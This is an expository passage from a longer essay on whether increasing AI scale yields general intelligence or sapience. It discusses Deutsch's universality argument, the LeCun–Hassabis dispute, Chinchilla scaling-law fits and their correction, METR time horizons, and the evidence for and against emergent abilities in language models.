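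Deutsch then considers a suggestion, which he attributes to the astronomer Martin Rees, that aliens might have special brain hardware for comprehending something humans never could, just as apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that any part of a brain affects the rest by sending electrical signals and changing the concentrations of chemicals. An artificial device could calculate the same signals and chemical changes, so a person fitted with it would gain the missing ability. On this view, later minds may be faster and have more memory, but we could eventually understand any idea that they could.

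Patel objects that more than a fifth of American adults are in the lowest band of a literacy survey and cannot do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He doubts that they could all understand quantum computing. Except in cases of brain damage, Deutsch attributes such differences to software, meaning acquired ideas and habits. He compares these adults to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel then cites a correlation of about 0.8 between the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart. Deutsch suggests that parents may treat such twins alike in ways that nobody has measured, and allows that some software is inborn. This makes his theory hard to test, since he could attribute almost any lasting difference between healthy people to software.

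Deutsch doesn't think that size is enough to produce a mind. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, presents his view that AI will arrive in a "jump to universality", and that getting better at imitating humans brings a chatbot no closer to thinking. Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, reports a similar point from a talk by Deutsch, that progress in AI is not progress in artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the breadth of a human mind. Deutsch agrees with the open-ended view that many kinds of system could be sapient, but rejects the critical-mass theory. He sets no limit on what minds can come to understand, and denies that any mind could be fundamentally more intelligent than a human.

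### What a larger brain might add

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram agrees that universality is common, but he doesn't think it explains what brains do. His principle of computational equivalence holds that most systems above a low threshold can carry out computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* applies this principle to many natural processes as well as to computers. If he is right, universality does not distinguish minds from natural processes such as turbulent water.

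In Wolfram's account, a brain's main work is to turn a vast amount of sensory data into a few decisions. It could not do this by simulating the world in detail, because many processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that there is no faster way to find the result than to go through every step. Other processes have shortcuts. To find the weekday 1,000 days from now, you can divide 1,000 by 7 and count forward by the remainder, 6, instead of counting every day. Wolfram thinks that brains survive by finding such shortcuts, and that a bigger brain could hold more of them at once.

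He expects this to change language. Human languages have roughly 30,000 common words, whereas current neural networks can contain millions of clusters of activity that resemble concepts. A bigger brain might use a single word where we need a phrase. Its speech would be faster, but its words would take longer to learn and leave less room for shades of meaning, a trade-off of the kind the bounded view predicts. An adult's working memory holds about five to seven items, and a larger one should also allow more deeply nested sentences.

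A bigger brain might also improve control of the body or machines. People can fly helicopters, but they could not fly quadcopters until digital controllers took over most of the piloting. Wolfram suspects that a bigger brain could manage without the controller. Deutsch would presumably count the controller as the kind of extra hardware that removes the limit. But a pilot who uses a controller still can't balance four rotors unaided, so whether a human can fly a quadcopter depends on whether the controller counts as part of the pilot.

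Artificial neural networks have passed several thresholds in ability as they have grown, and Wolfram wonders what further thresholds might lie beyond the human brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, though he doesn't predict a definite one. In his experience, most advanced abstractions turn out to require familiar patterns of thought once he understands them, but a few have overturned his intuitions. He expects a larger brain to get further with abstraction, but thinks some irreducible processes will always be beyond any finite brain. These are conjectures from analogy, and Wolfram suggests that experiments with artificial networks could test some of them.

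### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly* reports the exchange that followed. LeCun argued that human intelligence seems general only to humans. He gave the example of chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because they lack the speed and memory to search many lines of play.

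Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, but argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines". He was more impressed that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

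Hassabis's concession removes much of the apparent conflict. He was describing what a kind of system could learn without practical limits, while LeCun meant what humans achieve within them. LeCun also accepts that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", according to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum. A comment there observes that many people would call such a machine generally intelligent.

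They do disagree about how soon this will happen. LeCun dismissed predictions of AGI within a year or two as delusional. In January 2026, Hassabis told an audience at Davos that AI systems were then "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). By May he thought AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. But they could agree on a forecast and still disagree about whether to call the result general.

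### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and three co-authors developed his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They propose replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills, but leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

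They reply to Hassabis that finite memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems, even if brains are roughly universal, which they doubt. In their view, humans feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

Goldfeder and colleagues also object to definitions that require a machine to be able to do anything computable. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and then restate it in terms of energy. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. But the energy argument is separate from the theorem, because the theorem would hold even if energy were unlimited and the energy argument doesn't require all problems to be equally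 likely.

A skill that takes a finite amount of energy to learn can cover infinitely many tasks. There are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, but a child who learns to add doesn't have to learn each sum separately. Performing every sum would take unlimited energy, but nobody needs to do that. If a fixed amount of energy is divided equally among *n* tasks, each task's share does approach zero as *n* grows, but that share is a poor guide to ability when one method solves many tasks.

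Sharing also helps when each task requires some learning of its own. Suppose that learning a subject from scratch takes 100 units of energy, and that 90 of these go to skills every subject needs, such as reading. With 1,000 units, separate learners could master 10 subjects. A single learner would spend the 90 units once and 10 more on each subject, and so could master 91. The energy would still run out, so no finite mind could master an endless list of subjects that each required some extra energy. But this learner could master a new subject with a tenth of the energy a beginner would need. Broad knowledge would increase the speed of learning, which Goldfeder and colleagues use to measure SAI.

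They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and they recommend giving AI systems generic knowledge by training them on unlabelled data. But they add that tasks can also compete for a network's capacity, which worsens performance. The net effect will depend on the tasks. Goldblum and colleagues report experiments suggesting that quite distant subjects share useful structure, and note that neural networks have gradually replaced many methods designed for a single domain.

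Specialists still have an advantage when budgets are equal. In the example, a learner that spent all 1,000 units on one subject would have 910 for its particular details, while the broad learner would have 10. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, an AI system built to predict protein structures, and argue that a machine that must both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either task. In conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) likewise describe the successful protein models as highly specialised, but note the hope that more generic models will follow.

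This trade-off is real, but it doesn't show that a general mind is impossible. A generalist with more resources could outperform a specialist with fewer, and it could surpass humans without being the best machine at anything. It could also contain specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for systems that send each problem to a dedicated component, and Wolfram notes that language models already use separate software for some calculations. A machine that combined a broad learner with many such components would meet Goldfeder and colleagues' definition of SAI, and most people would probably call it general.

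### What universality means in practice

Whether a problem can be solved in practice can depend on how much time and memory counts as "enough". Deutsch himself mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. He accepts that we could not solve many versions of it within the age of the universe. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible routes, and someone who checked one per second would finish in about two days. With 20 cities, the same person would need about 1.9 billion years. A machine that checked a billion routes per second would finish 20 cities in about two years, but 25 would take it almost 10 million years. Extra speed helps enormously up to a point, but for longer lists only a better method would help.

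A limit on memory can also limit understanding. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and that finite memory restricts which theories a mind can consider. Paper adds storage, but a person still can't consider everything on it at once. Suppose an AI system explains a new theory using a calculation of 10¹⁵ steps. A person could in principle follow the calculation by hand, but at one step per second it would take about 32 million years, and they might finish without understanding the theory. Deutsch would propose enlarging the person's memory and speeding up their thinking. If that worked, it would show that the theory was never beyond humans in principle, but an unaided person still couldn't grasp it.

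Universality is therefore a reason to think that no computable skill is exclusive to brains, but it doesn't make two universal minds equally capable. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a brain that runs a million times faster than ours. By Deutsch's standard it might differ from ours only in degree, yet in an hour it could solve problems that would take an unaided human more than a century.

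## What happens when one kind of system is made larger

Researchers can enlarge a neural network by a chosen amount and measure what changes, which nobody can do with a brain. In language models, loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters and data grow, and developers use results from small models to predict those of large ones. This pattern is the best evidence that size matters. Whether size is enough depends on how far the curve continues and how much lower loss improves ability.

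### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data and compute. A widely used one is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss. The unit here is the nat, which uses natural logarithms instead of base 2, so 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.
- N is the number of parameters. A/N^a is the loss due to the network's limited size, and it shrinks towards zero as the network grows.
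- D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. B/D^b is the loss due to limited data.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the two terms shrink.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text.

The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which word will follow "My sister's name is". Similarly, no predictor of fair coin tosses can get its average loss below 0.69 nats, however intelligent it is. But this floor does not limit a model to human-level ability. Some texts state a hard problem and then its answer, and a model that reliably predicted the answer would have to solve the problem, even if it had taken the author years.

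Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the fit, its limited size added 0.083 to the floor of 1.69 and its limited data added 0.163, for a loss of about 1.94. Ten times the parameters would divide the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and ten times the data would divide the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9.

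*Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the original charts and found that the published values fitted that data badly. The table gives the loss under the published values and under the replication's.

| Model | Loss, 2022 fit | Loss, 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.891 | 1.929 |
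| Ten times the data | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| Ten times both | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | 1.853 | 1.892 |

Increasing both the parameters and the training data tenfold requires about 100 times the training compute. Under the 2022 fit, this lowers the loss by only 6 per cent, but it removes half the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor. The probability the model typically gives the correct next token rises from 14.4 to 16.3 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent at the floor. Another hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about half as much as the first.

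The correction raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, a change slightly larger than the reduction from the first hundredfold increase, so the floor is a poor guide to where progress will end. Besiroglu and colleagues also calculated that margins of error as narrow as the original ones would have required over 600,000 training runs.

In both versions, adding parameters without adding data lowers the loss by only a limited amount. An infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's data would have a higher loss than one ten times Chinchilla's size trained on ten times the data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. The 2022 fit gives it a loss of 1.99, worse than Chinchilla's, although Gopher was four times as large and took about as much compute to train.

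The design of a network also affects whether it gains from size. In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) treat a scaling law as the rate at which performance approaches a limit when data, parameters and training steps all grow. They prove that performance has such a limit, as more blocks are stacked in a network, only under certain conditions. One is that, beyond some depth, no block increases the distance between two inputs. If each of 100 blocks doubled a small difference, the difference would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰. Shu and colleagues find that networks built like OpenAI's GPT-2 meet the conditions, while those built like its predecessor GPT-1 do not.

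These fits describe how one family of models learned to predict text in 2022. Genewein and colleagues report that such formulas have predicted the performance of much larger models in the same family remarkably well but failed in some other settings.

### Why lower loss is not the same as more ability

Loss is an average over all text, and a particular skill may affect very little of that text. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the model has become good at arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.002. The hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by more than 50 times as much, and the formula doesn't predict which skills will account for the drop.

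Ability can also rise much faster than the accuracy of single predictions. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. A test that counts only complete successes can therefore show a sudden jump even when accuracy per step improved steadily. Abilities that seem absent in smaller models and present in larger ones are called emergent. Shu and colleagues cite research that attributes much of their apparent suddenness to this kind of scoring.

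Once a model gets nearly every step of a task right, further reductions in loss add little to its score on that task, though they may help with longer ones. The same fall in loss can therefore improve one ability a lot and another hardly at all.

### Whether there is a single dial

If all of a model's abilities depended on one quantity, developers could raise its intelligence as a whole. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for such a quantity in people. They start with a table of many people's scores on many tests and look for a few numbers per person that reproduce most of the table. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, a single number, called the general factor, accounts for much of the variation in scores.

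Language models show a strong general factor. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a factor that accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in scores. The factor's correlation with model size was only 0.49, so a linear relationship with size would explain about a quarter of its variation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one dimension captured about 80 per cent of the variation across standard benchmarks, and three captured about 97 per cent. Within a family of models, the main dimension rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but some families scored higher on it than others with the same compute.

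Other analyses have found more than one factor. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found that describing the performance of 29 models on 27 tasks required three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

A general factor describes differences between models, so its strength depends on which models the researchers include. Among children aged 5 to 15, height, vocabulary and running speed rise together because all three rise with age, but this doesn't mean tall people in general know more words. Larger language models usually get more training data and better training methods than smaller ones, which would also make their scores on different tests rise together. A sample limited to the strongest models would probably show a weaker factor.

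Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, but tests of practical work suggest that this number leaves out a great deal. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the group's standard for an employee.

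The evaluator METR found a similar gap in tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Both definitions discussed earlier include judgement in sapience, so a high general factor on benchmarks is weaker evidence of sapience than of general intelligence.

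### Progress by late 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success varies with that time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50 per cent.

In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026 with tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year.

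These numbers are easier to interpret if we assume that each hour of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. A horizon of one hour then implies a 50 per cent risk per hour, and a horizon of 40 hours implies about 1.7 per cent. Each further doubling of the horizon requires roughly halving the risk. A model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 13 hours.

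The trend in time horizons is more certain than the estimate for any single model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR soon estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its suite contained too few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

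Progress has also made existing abilities cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for four hundredths of a cent. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, perhaps because companies could briefly charge more for a new ability. Prices are an imperfect measure of technical efficiency, since companies that run at a loss may be subsidising their users.

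### How much of the gain comes from size

The cost of reaching a fixed score can't fall 13-fold each year through size alone, because a larger network of the same design costs more to run. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of the past decade into three factors. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have produced the threefold yearly saving in compute described earlier. Multiplied together, these have the same effect as an 11-fold yearly increase in compute.

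On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into shares that add up, algorithms account for about 45 per cent of this growth, spending for 38 per cent and hardware for 17 per cent. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate of 6-fold a year for algorithms, which would raise the share for algorithms to 58 per cent. These are shares of growth in "effective compute", and it is much harder to estimate how much ability each factor has added. Algorithms and size also depend on each other, because some methods help only in large models.

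The split leaves out two methods that are now very important. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning, have begun to take as much compute as the original training on text, and even more. The second is letting models reason for longer before they answer. This improves their answers without adding parameters, but with today's models the gains soon level off.

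Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. In these fields, software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. It found no similar acceleration on another test, where models could not use external tools, though the data were limited. This pattern suggests that reinforcement learning caused much of the recent acceleration and that it may help less with other work.

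Part of that boost may be temporary. If reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold by raising the total budget 9 per cent. Once it takes half the budget, another tenfold increase requires 5.5 times the total. Unless methods improve, the gains from reinforcement learning should then slow to the growth rate of the whole budget.

### The case that scaling stalls

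The scaling law implies that a shortage of data would limit larger networks. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output is a poor substitute because it can make them worse.

But developers can also turn compute into better data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its network suggested moves, a search examined where they led, and DeepMind trained the network to suggest the moves that the search rated highest. The improved network then made the next search stronger. A language model can learn mathematics in a similar way, by writing many attempted proofs and training on those that pass an automatic check. Data need not run out in such fields, but this method is harder to use where nobody can quickly judge an answer.

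Another argument is that returns to scale are already diminishing. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) projected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and concluded that each tenfold increase in compute would eventually add only one or two percentage points. The projected curve levels off near 95 per cent. It is anchored on only two models, and it uses an exponent of 0.34 for compute, although the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that value for the number of parameters.

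A percentage score would also flatten near the top even if ability kept growing. Going from 90 to 95 per cent halves the number of errors, and so does going from 95 to 97.5, but the second improvement looks half as large. Time horizons grew rapidly after Shukla's article appeared, which shows that a flattening exam score is a bad guide to overall progress. This growth doesn't refute his claim about scale alone, because developers were also improving their methods.

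The most ambitious argument is that human concepts limit what models can learn. Genewein and colleagues call this the "abstraction barrier" and credit the idea to Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's contributors. Current models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new concepts, because an experiencing agent must connect symbols to physical reality. On this view, a model may recombine human ideas with superhuman speed and memory but remain confined to them.

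To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with text that includes only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would discover general relativity. This seems right, but no individual human of that period could have done so either. Humanity needed centuries of instruments, experiments and mathematics to get there, so the thought experiment compares one model with the work of a civilisation. Genewein and colleagues allow that large groups of AI systems might achieve superintelligence even if each member stayed near the human level.

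### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

AI systems proved a series of major mathematical results in 2026, several of which Genewein and colleagues list. One is OpenAI's proof that a solution to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force, can "blow up", meaning that some quantity in it grows without bound within a finite time. Another is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's systems also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with Lean versions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve in the worst case.

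Nobody had published these proofs before, so a model's results can go beyond those of the people it learned from. This rules out the simplest version of the human-concept cap, the idea that a model can only reproduce what humans already know. It also shows that a shortage of human text can matter less when a computer can check the work.

Lerchner's version is harder to test. People posed the Navier–Stokes problem and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in human concepts, and the proofs could in principle consist only of new combinations of familiar ideas. A defender of the abstraction barrier can therefore accept all the proofs. But if recombining human concepts is enough to solve problems that human specialists had not solved, the barrier allows abilities above the human level, at least in mathematics. The barrier might matter more in physics or biology, where a new concept has to pass experimental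 tests. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions and living organisms limit the speed of such tests, however quickly an AI system produces hypotheses.

The proofs are weaker evidence about the effect of size, because current models differ from those of 2022 in their algorithms, reinforcement learning and reasoning time as well as in scale. A model as large as today's but trained with 2022 methods would be a fairer test. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to the newer methods because a checker can reject a wrong proof at once. When a model chooses a new research direction, it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and even then the outcome may depend on luck.

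## The critical-mass theory: whether enough size produces a mind

Larger networks predict text better, but the critical-mass theory is the much stronger claim that any system becomes sapient once it is large enough. The image behind the theory comes from Turing's 1950 discussion of Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. Turing wrote that, on that view, an idea put into a machine would produce a brief response and then nothing, like a piano string struck by a hammer.

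Turing then compared the mind to an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought that most human minds were "sub-critical", because an idea presented to them led on average to less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" were "super-critical" and could turn one idea into a whole theory. He considered animals' minds definitely sub-critical, and asked whether a machine could be made super-critical.

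### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

If each idea prompts *m* further ideas on average, one idea leads to *m* ideas, which lead to *m*² more, and so on. Counting the first idea, the expected total is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + ... = 1/(1 − m), for m below 1

The total is 2 when *m* is 0.5, 10 when *m* is 0.9 and 100 when *m* is 0.99. When *m* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small change in *m* therefore matters far more near 1. Raising *m* from 0.5 to 0.51 adds only 0.04 of an idea, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 removes the limit.

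Because *m* is an average, many chains of ideas would still die out in a super-critical mind. If each idea has a 60 per cent chance of prompting two more and otherwise prompts none, *m* is 1.2. The chance *q* that a chain dies out then satisfies *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*². The relevant solution is 2/3, so about a third of chains would keep growing.

The formula leaves open what determines *m*. In a pile, size affects it because neutrons escape through the surface. Doubling the width of a cube multiplies its surface by 4 and its volume by 8, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. But size is enough only if the material is right. A heap of lead never becomes critical, however large it is, and neither does natural uranium on its own, which needs something like graphite to slow the neutrons down.

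Turing didn't suggest what might correspond to escaping neutrons in a mind. Size is also an unlikely explanation for his examples, since he thought only some human minds were super-critical, and adult brains differ little in size. A defender could reply that if most people have an *m* close to 1, a slightly larger brain might raise it above 1. But education or interest could do that just as easily, and the same person might be super-critical about chess and sub-critical about tax law.

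A long chain of ideas can also be worthless. A program that answered every sentence with two random sentences would have an *m* of 2. Turing noted later in the article that two people can both reason soundly, yet one is brilliant and the other "footling" because of the steps they choose to take next. Sapience includes that kind of judgement, which the formula doesn't measure.

Turing offered the comparison as a recitation "tending to produce belief" and didn't claim it was a convincing argument. He thought the main obstacle was programming rather than size, calling the problem "mainly one of programming". He would have been surprised if his conversation test required more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and he thought machines were probably fast enough already. He proposed writing a simple program like a child's mind and then educating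 it.

### From a novel to neural networks

In Robert Heinlein's 1966 novel about a revolt on the Moon, a computer becomes conscious because people keep adding parts to it. Cyberartsweb's *Mycroft Holmes, the First AI* quotes the passage. The computer controls freighters, which takes less than 1 per cent of its time, so the lunar authorities connect more memory, more neural nets and equipment for managing other computers. By its third year it has over one and a half times as many "neuristors" as a human brain has neurons, and it becomes a person, although nobody planned this or wrote a program for it.

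The physicist Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody could work out by simply extrapolating from a few. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) connects this idea to John Hopfield's 1982 proposal that useful computation could arise collectively in networks of many simple neurons. Neither claim implies that every large collection gains every property, and a desert has no mind even though it has far more grains of sand than a brain has neurons.

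AI researchers have often predicted a breakthrough once their systems had more of some ingredient. Humphrys, in *"Not Enough Stuff" Arguments in AI*, lists speed, neurons, data, time to learn and a diversity of parts, and thinks such predictions have largely proved right. This record is a good reason to expect gains from adding more. But only one of these ingredients, neurons, concerns the size of the network, so the record gives little support to the idea that size is enough on its own.

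### Abilities that appear in larger models

Large language models gave the theory its first experimental evidence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then did much better. The table shows the size at which some of these emergent abilities appeared.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters |
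|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written-out steps in 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Benefiting from written-out reasoning in word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Judging a word's meaning in context | PaLM | 540 billion |

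The last case is good evidence for the effect of size. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging words in context, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM kept the same general design. Its 62-billion-parameter version also did poorly, but its 540-billion-parameter version succeeded without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had thought might be needed.

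However, the sizes in the table differ by a factor of 13,500, so they don't suggest a single critical mass. Model families also differ on the same test, with GPT-3 beginning to do well at simple arithmetic at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given performance keeps falling, so a threshold measured in training compute would also soon be out of date.

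### How scoring can create a jump

Some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) reports that two scoring methods accounted for more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tests. One method gives credit only if every token of the answer is right, and the other, used for multiple-choice questions, only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option.

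As with the 20-step task described earlier, the chance of a fully right answer is *p* to the power *L*, where *p* is the accuracy per token, *L* is the number of tokens and the errors are independent. The errors are not really independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the approximation matches the published curves well. For a ten-token answer it gives:

| Accuracy per token | Answers fully right | Average number of wrong tokens |
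|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A model in the first row would usually get none of 100 test questions right, so it would appear to lack the ability completely. Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. If the probability of the right answer out of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score goes from 0 to 1. The squared error, which measures how far the probability is from 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

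Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied 2-digit numbers and added 4-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly enough. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

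Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can hide large errors. A model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724 may have only one token wrong, but it is out by 7,000. They also consider the test for emergence too strict. It divides the total improvement by the typical improvement between neighbouring model sizes, and Schaeffer and colleagues required a result above 100. If four models, from smallest to largest, scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the result would be only 8.5, although the last step looks like a jump. Wei and colleagues found sharp improvement even with partial credit on a few tasks, such as converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

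### Real jumps and the role of chance

More recent experiments show that some jumps are real, but that chance partly determines when they happen. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, because training is expensive. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers that set their starting parameters and the order of their training examples. The researchers trained them on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

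At many sizes, the models split into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. Larger models were more likely to have learned one. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the strict score with a continuous measure of error, so the strict scoring could not explain it.

An example shows how this produces both smooth curves and sudden jumps. Suppose that successful models score 80 per cent, failed ones score 0, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The average score then rises steadily, from 8 to 24, 40, 56 and 72 per cent. But a researcher who trains one model of each size might get 0, 0, 80, 80 and 80, and conclude that the third size is a critical mass. Another might get 0, 80, 0, 80 and 80.

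This may help reconcile findings that seem to conflict. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis of two sets of public models (1,186 and 4,569 models) that found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. Averaging over so many models would smooth out jumps in individual families. But chance doesn't explain everything. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Performance jumped on some of the other tasks and got worse with size on others.

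Sudden changes also happen while a single model is training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten of each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. A model can do this by finding where the current number last appeared and copying the number that followed it. Language models look back at earlier text through components called attention heads, each of which can learn to pick out different tokens.

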